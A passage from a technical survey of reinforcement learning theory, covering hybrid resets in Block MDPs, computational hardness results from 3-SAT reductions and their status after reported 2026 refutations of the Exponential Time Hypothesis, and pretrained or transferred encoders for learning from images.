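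### Resets and returns together

An agent that can return to visited states can study any image in detail, but it may never find an image of a good room. With resets, an agent sees plenty of good rooms but can't study one image long enough to distinguish it from a twin. Krishnamurthy and colleagues combine the two kinds of access, which they call hybrid resets. In the lock with twins, the robot can now return to one image from the last step and try both actions repeatedly. The image shows a good room if the correct action is always rewarded, a twin if the other action is always rewarded, and a bad room if the rewards are random. Once the robot can sort the images of the last step, it can do the same for the step before.

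Their algorithm, PLHR (Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets), extends this idea to all Block MDPs and any policy class. It requires μ to satisfy pushforward concentrability, which is pushforward coverability with the given μ in place of the best possible distribution.

PLHR does not try to learn what the next images look like. It builds a policy emulator, a small MDP in which every policy in Π has almost the same value as in the real environment:

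|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ ε for every π in Π,

where V̂^π is the value in the emulator. The learner can then calculate the value of every policy in the emulator and return the best. PLHR builds the emulator as follows:

1. It draws a limited number of images from μ at each step. These images are the emulator's states. PLHR estimates their rewards by returning to each image and trying every action.
2. Working backward from the last step, it takes each image and action and plays the action many times. This leads to new images, which are usually not in the emulator.
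3. It matches each new image with images in the emulator that have similar values. For every pair of emulator images, it has a test policy, which is the one whose value differs most between the two. PLHR returns to the new image, plays each test policy several times and keeps the matches that agree.
4. Before it moves to an earlier step, it checks the test policies for the current step in the real environment. If a measured value disagrees with the emulator, some transition in the emulator must be wrong. PLHR finds it, corrects it and resumes from there.

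The third step saves samples because comparing two images under every policy could take 2^H trials, whereas the number of test policies is only the square of the number of images in the emulator. The fourth step prevents errors from multiplying. A test policy with a slightly wrong value can match an image with the wrong state, which can double the error at the step before. The check keeps the test policies' errors below a limit that does not grow from step to step.

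A match requires more than similar values. The emulator must also reproduce how often each policy in Π takes each action within a group of matching images, because a policy may go left in some images of a room and right in others. PLHR adds this as a separate condition on the transitions.

The number of samples is at most

C_push⁴·S²⁴·A³⁰·H³⁹/ε¹⁸,

up to logarithmic factors, one of which contains the size of Π. For the 20-step lock with 60 latent states and two actions, this is more than 10^100, so the bound matters only because it is polynomial. In a simpler setting, with deterministic transitions and a way to request images of any latent state, order S⁵A²H⁵/ε² samples are enough.

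For Block MDPs, the results without a decoder class are as follows.

| Access | Π is policy complete | Π contains an optimal policy | Any Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full simulator, or return to visited states | exponential | exponential | exponential |
| Good reset distribution | polynomial | not sample-efficient | exponential |
| Both, with pushforward concentrability | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

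An agent that knows a small set of possible decoders needs polynomially many episodes, even if it can only play whole episodes from the start. Knowing such a set can therefore replace both the resets and the ability to return.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not know whether hybrid resets are enough beyond Block MDPs. In low-rank MDPs, an online agent that has only a policy class needs a number of samples exponential in d. Every environment with low pushforward coverability, including low-rank MDPs, has a small policy emulator, but the researchers have no sample-efficient way to build it. They also ask whether ordinary concentrability could replace pushforward concentrability. Their proof needs the stronger condition because the images drawn from μ must represent what follows every single image in the emulator, not just what a policy encounters on average.

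## Few samples but too much computation

A bound on the number of samples does not limit how long the learner computes between them. Several methods described so far, such as OLIVE and SimGolf, keep every candidate that fits the data and follow the most optimistic one. If a candidate is a list of 100 weights with ten possible values each, there are 10^100 candidates. The sample bounds include only the logarithm of this number, about 230, but no computer could check that many candidates one by one.

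A faster algorithm may still be found in some cases, but in others there is evidence that none exists. In the best-studied case, Q* and V* are both linear in known features, and polynomially many samples are enough.

### A logic puzzle as an environment

Kane, Lovett and colleagues proved in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such environments unless NP = RP. This holds even with a full simulator, deterministic transitions and two actions.

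The proof turns 3-SAT into an MDP. A 3-SAT formula has v variables, each true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". The task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT could be used to efficiently solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If NP = RP, a randomized polynomial-time algorithm could solve all of these problems without ever reporting a solution where none exists. Most computer scientists think NP = RP is very unlikely.

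Suppose exactly one assignment, w*, satisfies the formula. Each state of the MDP holds an assignment w, and in the starting state every variable is false. The agent has three actions, each of which flips one of the variables in the first clause that w violates. Because w* satisfies this clause and w does not, the two differ in at least one of the three variables. Flipping that variable brings the agent closer to w*, so the agent can reach w* in at most v steps.

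The episode ends when the agent reaches w* or after H steps. The agent then receives a reward of 1 with probability

( 1 − (l + dist(w, w*)) / (H + v) )^r

and 0 otherwise. Here l is the number of steps taken, dist(w, w*) is the number of variables in which the two assignments differ, and r is a whole number that sets the difficulty, with H = v^r.

A correct flip adds 1 to l and subtracts 1 from the distance, so it leaves the expression unchanged, while a wrong flip lowers it. The best strategy is therefore to go straight to w*, and the expression is the optimal value of every state. If we write true as +1 and false as −1, the distance equals (v − ⟨w, w*⟩)/2, so the value is a polynomial of degree r in the entries of w*. As in the guessing game with few actions, the value is therefore linear in products of these entries, and at most 2v^r features are enough. Q* is linear too, because each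 action leads to one known next state.

### Rewards too rare to help

To use a learning algorithm on a formula, a solver has to simulate the environment. It can compute the states, transitions and features from the formula. The only thing it can't compute is the reward after H steps without success, because this depends on the unknown w*. Kane and colleagues replace that reward with 0. The table shows how rarely the learner could detect the change with 100 variables.

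| r | Horizon H | Features | Chance of a reward after H steps without reaching w* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 2 × 10^4 | at most 10^−4 |
| 3 | 10^6 | 2 × 10^6 | at most 10^−12 |
| 4 | 10^8 | 2 × 10^8 | at most 10^−24 |

The rewards become rare much faster than the number of features grows. For any learning algorithm with running time d^q, choosing r = 8q makes the algorithm unlikely to receive even one of these rewards. If they are all replaced with 0, its probability of success therefore drops from 9/10 to no less than 7/8.

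A good policy must end at w*, since the optimal value is close to 1 for large v (at least 0.98 for 100 variables and r = 2). The solver follows the policy that the algorithm returns and checks whether the final assignment satisfies the formula. If no solution exists, the check always fails. The solver's running time is a polynomial of high degree, of order v^(8q + 16q²), which is v^24 for q = 1. A classical result by Valiant and Vazirani extends the argument from formulas with at most one solution to all of 3-SAT.

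To get down to two actions, Kane and colleagues split each choice into two steps, which at most roughly squares the number of features.

The hardness depends on the randomness of the last-level rewards, as it does in the tree with exponentially many doors. Without that randomness, on the order of dH steps of computation are enough.

### Exponential running times

In the first version of the construction, if r is fixed, a learner that runs for long enough sees rewards at the last level, which carry information about w*. Raising r prevents this but adds features, so Kane and colleagues could rule out running times only up to about d^(log d / log log d), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. This stronger bound needs a stronger assumption, the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis (rETH), which states that for some constant c > 0, no randomized algorithm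 solves 3-SAT with v variables in time 2^(cv).

*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) makes the last-level rewards exponentially rare without adding many features. It divides the episode into rounds of v steps, and each variable comes up once per round. At the start of a round, the environment presents violated clauses, and the agent must flip a variable in each. When there are no more violated clauses whose variables are all unused in that round, the environment presents the remaining variables one at a time, and the agent may leave them unchanged.

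The chance of a final reward is a product with one factor per round, and each factor shrinks as the agent makes more flips. To guarantee enough forced flips, the proof uses formulas that either have a solution or have at least a fixed share of their clauses violated by every assignment. Until the agent has practically solved such a formula, it must flip a fixed share of the variables in every round. Over on the order of v³ rounds, the product falls to about e^(−cv) for some constant c.

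The best policy corrects every wrong variable by the end of the next round, so only two factors of its value depend on w*. Each is a polynomial of degree two, so about v⁴ features are enough. The horizon is also of order v⁴. Under rETH, the running time must be exponential in the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. A second choice of parameters gives a bound exponential in √H, but it requires at least H^(log H) features. The best known algorithms take time exponential in the smaller of d and √H, so the second bound is almost tight in terms of the horizon.

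### Linear values for some policies

All-policy linearity allows efficient computation with a simulator, but linearity of Q* and V* alone does not unless NP = RP. Karimi and Tan studied an intermediate condition they call partial q^π-realizability, which requires the features to fit the Q-function of every policy in a given set Π. The learner must find a policy nearly as good as the best one in Π.

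They also start from a formula, but their environment is a binary tree in which the agent sets one variable per level. The final reward is the share of clauses that the finished assignment satisfies. For example, take the formula

(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or not x₃).

Of the eight leaves, six give a reward of 1. The assignments false-true-false and true-false-true each violate one clause and give 1/2.

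Π contains the policies that take the same action in every state of a level, as the linear policies with one weight per level do in the tree with one rewarded leaf. The features give the number of clauses already satisfied and what remains of each undecided clause. After the agent sets x₁ to true and x₂ to false, the first clause is satisfied and only "not x₃" remains of the second. Because a policy in Π makes the same later choices from every state of a level, the weights can encode which of the possible remaining clauses those choices will satisfy, so its Q-function is linear in the features. This takes 27 features for three variables and on the order of n³ for n variables.

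In this family, a learner that knows the construction can read the whole formula from the features of the two actions in the first state, so samples are not the obstacle. But it still has to find the best assignment, and Håstad proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 7/8 of the largest possible number of satisfied clauses. Karimi and Tan conclude that getting within 0.05 of the best policy in Π is NP-hard. For softmax policies, which choose actions at random with probabilities that depend on the weights, they assume rETH and prove a bound exponential in about d^(1/3).

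One limitation is that one set of features defines the policies and another fits their values. Karimi and Tan leave open whether the problem stays hard if the same features must do both.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The hypothesis is false. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of it in October, and the proof has a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean. OpenAI published its own refutation that same month. Lance Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as about

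2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

for n variables. By late November a simpler refutation was available, as Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. The algorithms from Anthropic and OpenAI are deterministic, so they refute rETH as well, because a deterministic algorithm is a randomized one that never uses its coin.

The effect on the bounds above depends on what each one assumed.

| Result | Assumption | Status |
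|---|---|---|
| Linear Q* and V*: no polynomial-time algorithm | NP ≠ RP | stands |
| Linear Q* and V*: more than about d^(log d / log log d) time | rETH | proof no longer applies |
| Linear Q* and V*: exponential in d^(1/4) and H^(1/4), or in √H | rETH | proof no longer applies |
| Partial q^π-realizability, greedy policies: NP-hard | P ≠ NP | stands |
| Partial q^π-realizability, softmax policies: exponential in d^(1/3) | rETH | proof no longer applies |
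| Lower bounds on samples, such as 2^H for nearly correct features | none about computation | stand |

The lower bounds on samples are unaffected because they already allow the learner unlimited computing time, so even a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would not help a robot that has not yet visited the rewarded leaf.

The bounds that have lost their proofs may still be true, as Fortnow points out about all the results that rested on the hypothesis. The reductions are still valid, and they turn any sufficiently fast learner into a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. For example, a learner with running time d^O(log d / log log d) would give an algorithm that solves formulas with at most one solution in time 2^O(v / log v). OpenAI's algorithm is slower, with an exponent larger by a factor of order √(log v) · log log v, so the new result doesn't provide such a learner.

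One could also replace rETH with a weaker assumption, for example that solving 3-SAT with v variables and on the order of v clauses takes time 2^(v/polylog v), where polylog v is some power of log v. The new algorithms don't contradict this. The same proof would give bounds of the same form, since the 2023 bounds already ignore logarithmic factors. But after October there is less reason to trust an assumption that differs from the refuted one only by logarithmic factors.

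Nothing has changed in practice yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. A faster algorithm for 3-SAT also doesn't automatically speed up other problems. Fortnow explains that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

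### When recognizing the state is the hard part

The algorithms for Block MDPs use supervised learning for their hardest computations, such as training the encoder. Their guarantees assume that the subroutine for this step, called an oracle, finds a good enough solution. Finding one can be computationally intractable even with two latent states.

For example, suppose a picture has 100 pixels, each black or white, and the latent state is whether a secret subset of them contains an even or an odd number of white ones. The robot answers "even" or "odd" and earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. The decoder class contains one decoder for each of the 2^100 subsets, so log|Φ| is only 69, and a few hundred pictures with their rewards contain enough information to identify the right one. But computing it means solving Learning Parities with Noise (LPN), which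 has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Without the noise, a little over 100 pictures would give enough linear equations to calculate the subset almost instantly.

In 2024, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi showed in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that exploration can be hard even when this kind of prediction is easy, if LPN is as hard as cryptographers believe. They constructed Block MDPs in which exploration takes more computation than the matching regression problem, where the learner predicts noisy labels from pictures and the average label depends only on the latent state. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can find a good policy in every Block MDP, even with an oracle for this regression problem. Because the pictures in an episode depend on one another, they first had to show that LPN stays hard with data of this kind.

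The new algorithms for 3-SAT don't settle how hard LPN is. The direct way to write n noisy parities of n pixels as a 3-SAT formula needs on the order of n² variables. An algorithm whose running time has an exponent only slightly smaller than the number of variables is then much slower than trying all 2^n subsets of the pixels.

Rohatgi and Foster proved that, under a mild regularity condition, an oracle for two-context regression is necessary and sufficient for exploring Block MDPs when the agent plays whole episodes. In two-context regression, the learner predicts a label from a pair of observations, and the average label depends on both latent states. HOMER's task of distinguishing real transitions from fake ones has this form. If the agent can return to visited states, an oracle for regression on single observations is enough, so returning saves computation as well as samples. For low-rank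 MDPs, they gave cryptographic evidence that the corresponding oracle is not enough.

### Training with the latent state

Access to the latent states during training can save computation as well as many samples. In the example with the secret subset, a simulator could supply exact labels, so the learner would only have to solve linear equations. More generally, privileged expert distillation first trains an expert policy that takes the latent state as input, then trains a second policy to imitate the expert from images. The expert can therefore learn how to act without also having to learn to interpret images.

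In October 2025, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary reinforcement learning from images in *To Distill or Decide?*. In a true Block MDP, the second policy can in principle copy the expert exactly. They studied a perturbed version in which images are sometimes misleading. Suppose the expert always takes the left door in the hall and the right door in the yard, and a third door is safe in both. A robot that can't tell the hall from the yard should take the third door, but it will never learn this from the expert, which always knows where it is and so never takes that door.

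Their theory and their experiments with simulated walking robots suggest that the choice depends on how random the latent dynamics are. If the dynamics are nearly deterministic, earlier pictures help identify the current state, and imitation works well. With more randomness, earlier pictures are less informative, and reinforcement learning without access to the latent state can do better. They also found that the optimal policy for an agent that sees the latent state is not always the best one to imitate.

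## Encoders trained in advance on video, images or other tasks

The number of episodes an agent needs in a Block MDP grows with log|Φ|, which is large when the encoder is a neural network. Training the encoder in advance could replace some of these episodes with data that is easier to collect, such as videos, photographs or simulations of other tasks. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) distinguishes encoders that learn before the policy from encoders that learn together with it. It also classifies encoders by whether the policy's training still changes them. A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained weights, while a fine-tuned one continues to learn from the agent's rewards. Most of the theory is about frozen encoders, but recent robot experiments often fine-tune the encoder.

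### Latent states from video

Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) asked in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning* when video alone is enough to choose a good encoder. The videos are sequences of images without actions or rewards, and the people who made them may have had any goal or none. The learner uses them to choose an encoder from Φ, then freezes it. A standard tabular algorithm then learns the task, treating the encoder's output as the state.

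They proved that two common training methods work in a Block MDP:

- In forward prediction, the learner encodes an image and predicts the image k steps later.
- In temporal contrast, the learner sees two images and guesses whether the second came k steps after the first or from a different video. This is HOMER's task of telling real transitions from impostors, but without the action.

With enough videos, both methods recover the latent states up to a renaming. The agent then needs about as many episodes as if it could see the latent states, and this number does not depend on log|Φ|. The number of videos needed depends polynomially on log|Φ|.

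The theorem requires that the videos show every reachable latent state and that the people in them do not react to noise in the image. The classes the learner searches must also contain the right encoder and predictor. The most restrictive condition is that any two latent states must lead to distributions of later images in the videos that differ by at least some margin.

The combination lock with east and west rooms has no margin. If the people in the videos choose doors at random, the next picture shows the east room with probability 1/4, the west room with probability 1/4 and the dead end with probability 1/2, whichever of the two rooms came before. An encoder can therefore merge the two rooms without making the predictions worse. This does no harm in HOMER because its policies still take the picture as input. A robot with a frozen encoder receives only the merged group and has to choose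 the same door in both rooms, so it opens the lock no more often than random play.

Action labels would solve this. An encoder trained to predict the action from the current picture and a later one, as in MusIK, must distinguish the rooms because the correct door differs between them.

### When something else moves in the picture

A Block MDP allows noise in the images, but only noise that the environment draws afresh at every step. Passing cars are different, because a car in one frame is still nearby in the next. A Block MDP with exogenous noise therefore has a second hidden variable ξ, which changes by its own rule:

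s′ ~ T(· | s, a),  ξ′ ~ T_ξ(· | ξ),  x ~ q(· | s, ξ).

The agent's actions affect s but not ξ, and ξ does not affect s. The image determines both s and ξ, but the reward depends only on s, so the ideal encoder would keep s and discard ξ.

Misra and colleagues proved that video alone is not always enough to learn such an encoder. In their construction, each episode has only two steps. Suppose a robot faces d lamps, each on or off with equal probability. The robot has two buttons wired to one of the lamps, but it doesn't know which one. Button 0 toggles that lamp, and button 1 leaves it unchanged.

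The robot earns a reward of 1 if the wired lamp is on at the end, so it should press button 0 when that lamp is off and button 1 when it is on. Every other lamp switches with probability 1/3, whatever the robot does.

If the person in the videos presses button 0 a third of the time, the wired lamp switches with probability 1/3, like the others. The videos then look the same whichever lamp is wired, so even infinitely many of them don't identify it. An encoder trained on them has to represent the states of all the lamps, which takes 2^d outputs, whereas two would be enough if the wired lamp were known.

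The theorem holds for any target accuracy ε. With d = 1/(4ε) lamps and any encoder with at most 2^(d−1) outputs, the agent loses more than ε for at least one choice of the wired lamp, however many videos and episodes it has. With 25 lamps, for example, an agent whose encoder has about 17 million outputs can still lose more than 0.01. The bound on the number of outputs grows exponentially with 1/ε, not with the horizon.

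Compact encoders can lose much more than 0.01. Suppose there are 1,000 lamps and the encoder has 1,024 possible outputs, so it can pass on at most ten bits. Because the lamps are independent, the output carries at most 0.01 bits about at least one of them. A robot that relies on this output can guess that lamp's state correctly at most 56% of the time. If that lamp is the wired one, the robot earns at most 0.56 instead of 1.

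With action labels, about twenty transitions are enough to identify the wired lamp. That lamp switches exactly when the person presses button 0, while any other lamp matches by chance with probability 5/9 per transition. After 20 transitions, the expected number of wrong lamps that still match is 999 · (5/9)^20, or about 0.008. The robot could also find the lamp on its own within a few dozen episodes if it saw the picture instead of the encoder's output. The lower bound therefore depends on the encoder being compact and frozen as well as on the missing labels.

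This suggests collecting a few action labels. Misra and colleagues describe Video PreTraining, a system that learned to infer actions from a small labelled set of Minecraft videos and then labelled a much larger set. Methods that guess "latent actions" without labels are still subject to the lower bound, because they can mistake noise for actions.

Real videos may be easier than the lamp example. If a small encoder can't memorize everyone in a crowd, tracking the agent may be the best way for it to predict the next frame. Misra and colleagues suggest that video could be enough in this case, but leave the proof to future work.

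### Diamonds on the screen

They tested the methods in a 12 × 12 GridWorld, where the agent has to reach a key, and in two scenarios of the first-person shooter ViZDoom. As exogenous noise, they drew ten coloured diamonds over the image, each starting in a random place and moving along a fixed path. They used PPO to learn each task on top of a frozen encoder. For comparison, they also trained an encoder with ACRO, which is given the actions and trains the encoder to predict them from pairs of images.

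| Encoder | No diamonds | Moving diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | works | works, but much less well in GridWorld |
| Temporal contrast | works | fails |
| Autoencoder | works in ViZDoom, not in GridWorld | unpredictable |
| ACRO, with actions | works | best in all three environments |

Larger or more numerous diamonds made forward prediction much worse but affected ACRO less. In a GridWorld control experiment, the researchers redrew the diamonds at random in every frame, and both methods then lost little performance, even with many diamonds. The theory explains this difference well, since a Block MDP allows noise that is independent from frame to frame.

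The lower bound concerns noise that looks exactly like the agent, so it does not explain why temporal contrast failed when the noise was diamonds, which look nothing like a player. A second result of Misra and colleagues fits better. In a small example, the latent state and the noise both change predictably, and the learner has to choose between an encoder for one and an encoder for the other. Temporal contrast scores the two equally, because either is enough to tell whether two frames belong together. Forward prediction has to reproduce the pixels, so the encoder for whichever variable controls more of them scores better. Forward prediction therefore selects the encoder for the latent state as long as the noise controls less than half of the image.

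### Features from other tasks

An encoder can also come from other tasks in which the agent has already acted. Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study K source tasks and one target task. All of them are low-rank MDPs with the same unknown features φ(s, a), but each has its own second factor μ. The target's factor must be a combination of the sources' factors:

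μ_target(s′) = α₁(s′)·μ₁(s′) + ... + α_K(s′)·μ_K(s′).

The weights may differ for each next state s′. For example, the tasks could take place in the same building with different wall colours and lighting. Every picture in the target must then resemble a picture from at least one source.

The learner fits φ to data from all the sources, freezes it and runs LSVI-UCB in the target. It needs on the order of ᾱ²d³H⁴/ε² episodes there, where ᾱ measures the total size of the weights. Apart from ᾱ², this is the bound for a linear MDP with known features. For d = 10, H = 20 and ᾱ = 1, the bound is 1.6 × 10^8/ε². With ten actions, the best bound for learning the features in the target itself is about 2,000 times larger, not counting the factor for the size of the class.

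Reducing the number of target episodes this way makes sense only if source data take almost no effort to collect. With five source tasks and the same d, H and number of actions, the proof allows for more than 10^21 simulator queries per source task for each episode in the target task.

### Why the source tasks need a simulator

The method also needs a simulator for each source task, and Agarwal and colleagues proved that this requirement is unavoidable in the worst case. Suppose one source task shows the hall and the yard in red light, and the other shows them in blue light. In both tasks, the robot stays in whichever room it starts in. There are two candidate encoders:

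| Picture | Encoder 1 | Encoder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red hall | A | A |
| Red yard | B | B |
| Blue hall | A | B |
| Blue yard | B | A |

Within each source task, both encoders separate the two rooms perfectly, so no amount of ordinary play in those tasks can show which encoder is correct. The choice matters if the light in the target task is red or blue at random, because encoder 2 gives the red hall and the blue yard the same label. If the correct door is the left one in the hall and the right one in the yard, a robot that sees only encoder 2's labels chooses correctly half the time.

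With a simulator, the learner can load the picture of the red hall into the blue task. The robot stays in the hall, so the next picture shows the blue hall, and the learner can tell that both pictures show the same place. The algorithm systematically takes states from one source task and continues from them in another, so the simulator must accept pictures that its own task would never produce. Ordinary play is enough if every source task can produce every picture, but Agarwal and colleagues consider this condition too strong for most practical problems.

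As with the lamps, the failure depends on freezing the encoder. If the robot could revise the labels in the target task, it would have only two encoders to choose between, and it could soon tell from its rewards which one was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues tested transfer on 25-step combination locks, using five random seeds. In one experiment, all tasks used the same images but had different dynamics. In the other, each source task had its own images, and the target task mixed them. The table gives the average number of episodes needed to solve the target lock.

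| Method | Shared images | Separate images |
|---|---|---|
| True features | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| Transfer, simulator in the sources | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| Transfer, ordinary play in the sources | 8,006 | not solved |
| Features from a single source | not solved | not solved |
| BRIEE from scratch | 181,450 | 85,000 |

The theory explains these results because the researchers designed the locks to meet or violate its conditions. Learned features did almost as well as the true ones and, with separate images, reduced the number of episodes by a factor of 11 compared with training from scratch. The reduction was larger with shared images, but the runs from scratch varied widely in that setting, with a standard deviation of about 148,000 episodes. These figures exclude episodes and queries in the source tasks. Agents with the true features still needed more than 7,000 episodes because they had to find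 the right doors even though they could recognize every room.

### Source tasks that are too similar

Sam, Chen and Yu (2024), in *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure*, measure how hard it is to build the target's features by combining those of the sources. Their coefficient α is the largest weight in the combination when the weights are chosen to make that largest weight as small as possible.

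For example, suppose two source tasks each provide one feature direction, the directions are 1 degree apart, and the target task needs the direction perpendicular to the first. Subtracting the two source directions and scaling up the small difference produces it, with weights of about 57. Any error in the source features grows by about the same factor, and averaging it out takes about 57², or 3,300, times as much data.

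Sam and colleagues proved that the learner needs at least about α² source samples. With fewer, it can't distinguish between two problems whose target features are perpendicular to each other, so the transferred features may be useless. The number of source samples their algorithm needs also grows as α², whereas the bound of Agarwal and colleagues grows as α⁵. But for low-rank MDPs, this number also grows with the number of states and actions, which rules out images. The algorithm also needs a simulator in the source tasks.

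With a single source task, α is at most 1, but with several it can be arbitrarily large. Adding a source to a set never increases α, because the learner can give the new source zero weight. Ideally, the sources differ from one another in the same ways that the target differs from them. If the sources are available only as fixed datasets, their coverage also matters. *Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization* (Bose, Du and Fazel, 2024) shows that one dataset can fill gaps in another.

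### Pretrained encoders for robot arms

Engineers often start from an encoder trained on photographs or on demonstrations of the task, and fine-tune it. In *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Hung, Dong and colleagues tested whether this speeds up learning on 18 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as fitting a nut onto a peg or plugging in a USB stick. Three of the tasks came from the robomimic benchmark and 15 from RLBench. The robot received a reward only when it succeeded, but it started with a set of successful demonstrations, which reduced the need for exploration.

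The main experiments used EXPO, an algorithm that trains a critic (a network that estimates the Q-function) on demonstrations and new experience. Only the initialization differed between runs, with three seeds per task:

- random weights
- an encoder trained to imitate the demonstrated actions
- an encoder trained by temporal contrast on the demonstrations
- DINOv2, a general vision model trained on 142 million images
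- an encoder from a critic trained offline on the demonstrations
- Value Representation Pretraining (VRP), the researchers' own method.

VRP also trains a critic offline but adds a contrast between actions. It raises the predicted values of demonstrated actions and of similar actions from an imitation policy, and lowers the values of other actions that the critic rates highly. It then transfers only the encoder and the critic's first layer.

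The table shows average success rates in per cent at the end of training. The last column comes from a separate test with PPO.

| Initialization | EXPO, robomimic | EXPO, RLBench | PPO, robomimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.4 |
| Imitation | no gain on average | no gain on average | 94.0 |
| Temporal contrast | no gain on average | no gain on average | 89.6 |
| DINOv2 | no gain on average | no gain on average | 90.6 |
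| Offline critic | 89.7 | 83.7 | 95.7 |
| VRP | 97.8 | 90.5 | 96.8 |

Across all 18 tasks with EXPO, VRP raised the success rate from 81.0% to 91.7% and was 2.08 times as sample-efficient as random initialization. Hung and colleagues calculated this factor by comparing how many steps each method took to reach the same success rates and averaging the ratios. They left out any success rate that VRP never reached, which slightly favours VRP.

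The finding that ordinary pretraining gives little or no gain applies only to EXPO. With PPO, every pretrained encoder beat random initialization on average. Most of that difference came from the nut-and-peg task, where random initialization had a 64.2% success rate (standard error 16.5 points). On the other two tasks, every method had a success rate above 92%. Hung and colleagues suggest that imitation features are more useful in PPO because PPO also trains the encoder through the policy, while EXPO trains it only through the critic.

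The comparison also involves more than the encoders, because with EXPO the researchers transferred VRP's first critic layer too. When they transferred the encoder without that layer, the success rate on robomimic fell to 91%, the same as from scratch. With PPO, transferring only the encoder did help. DINOv2 may have been at a disadvantage because it received images of only 84 × 84 pixels, which it divides into a coarse grid of 6 × 6 patches. VRP needs successful demonstrations and a new encoder for every task, and the researchers did not test it on a real robot in this study.

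### What the critic looked at

The offline critics without the action contrast often ignored the camera image. In a successful demonstration, the arm's position alone shows how close the robot is to finishing. Hung and colleagues replaced either the arm's sensor readings or the image with those from another moment and measured how far the predicted value followed the change, with 1 meaning completely. One standard critic scored 0.90 for the sensor readings and 0.09 for the image, while VRP scored 0.35 for the sensor readings and 0.53 for the image. VRP's features also gave the best estimate of the object's angle relative to the gripper.

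This resembles the lock with two rooms that forward prediction cannot distinguish. In both cases, the encoder can do well in training without capturing the information that the policy needs later. But the theorems do not predict the robot results, because the lower bounds for video and for transfer assume a frozen encoder, and here the encoder kept learning. The guarantees also do not explain the success of VRP, since even features that give Q* exactly are not enough for sample-efficient learning in the worst case.

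The temporal-contrast encoder's features mostly separated one demonstration from another instead of showing how far the task had progressed. The objects start in a different place in each demonstration, so their layout may be enough to recognize which frames belong together, just as the diamonds were enough in GridWorld. The two failures are only partly alike, because the layout matters for the robot's task and the diamonds were irrelevant to the task in GridWorld.

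### Studies with other results

Many earlier studies found that pretrained encoders help. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) lists 14 studies of imitation learning and reinforcement learning. At least six report better sample efficiency, and five of those six include model-free reinforcement learning. The list shows that the results with EXPO are not a general rule. It does not contradict them, because it gives only the direction of each effect and the studies differ in their tasks, encoders and algorithms.

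Only one study on the list used model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns to predict what its actions will do and practises on those predictions. It tested frozen encoders, including DINOv2 and CLIP, in two such algorithms. The agents learned no faster and coped worse with changed scenes. The study's explanation is that frozen features can't adapt to what the model needs to predict.

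In September 2025, Jones and colleagues tested whether freezing the encoder explains the lack of a speed-up. They used the model-based algorithm DreamerV3 on a task of picking up objects and on a driving task, with three seeds each. For both DINOv2 and CLIP, they froze the encoder, fine-tuned the last quarter of its layers or fine-tuned all of it. None of these versions learned visibly faster than an encoder trained from scratch, so freezing can't be the only reason. Fine-tuned DINOv2 did reach the highest final return in driving, and the main benefit of pretraining was robustness to changes in the scene.

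A better encoder may also save little time because learning to encode images is already the quick part of training. In the training records, image reconstruction errors settled within 25,000 steps, even for the encoder trained from scratch, and reward prediction errors settled within 50,000. Errors in predicting how the environment changes took about 150,000 steps to settle.

This agrees with the theory, which separates the samples needed to recognize states from those needed to learn to act in them, although no theorem covers DreamerV3. In the locks with separate images, an agent that knew the true features needed over 90% fewer episodes. A similar comparison for robot arms would give the agent the exact positions of the objects and measure how much faster it learns. Hung and colleagues did not include one, so it is unclear how much of the possible reduction VRP achieves.

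## Whether policies learned from images carry over to new scenes

Under the guarantees for Block MDPs, the agent learns a good policy for the environment in which it trained. But a robot may train in one building and operate in another, and whether its policy still works depends on how the buildings differ.

### New pictures, new paint, new doors

Suppose a robot starts each episode in the hall or the yard, with equal probability, and chooses one door. It gets a reward of 1 for choosing the left door in the hall or the right door in the yard. During training, the hall has white walls and a ceiling lamp, while the yard has brick-red walls and no lamp. The robot then faces three tests, each with different demands.

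| Test | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| More pictures of the same rooms | individual images | emission distributions, transitions, rewards |
| Someone paints the hall brick-red | emission distributions | transitions, rewards |
| Someone rearranges the rooms behind the doors | transitions or rewards, and often the images too | perhaps only the actions |

The Block MDP guarantees cover the first test, because a policy's value is an average over all the images that each latent state can produce. There are 2^100 possible images, so almost all of them are new to the robot.

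They do not cover the second test. Suppose the decoder class contains one decoder that uses the wall colour and another that detects the lamp. Both label every training picture correctly, so training data cannot show which is better, just as ordinary play could not in the transfer example with red and blue light. After the repainting, the first decoder labels the hall "yard", so the robot goes right in both rooms and earns 0.5 on average. With the second decoder, it still earns 1.

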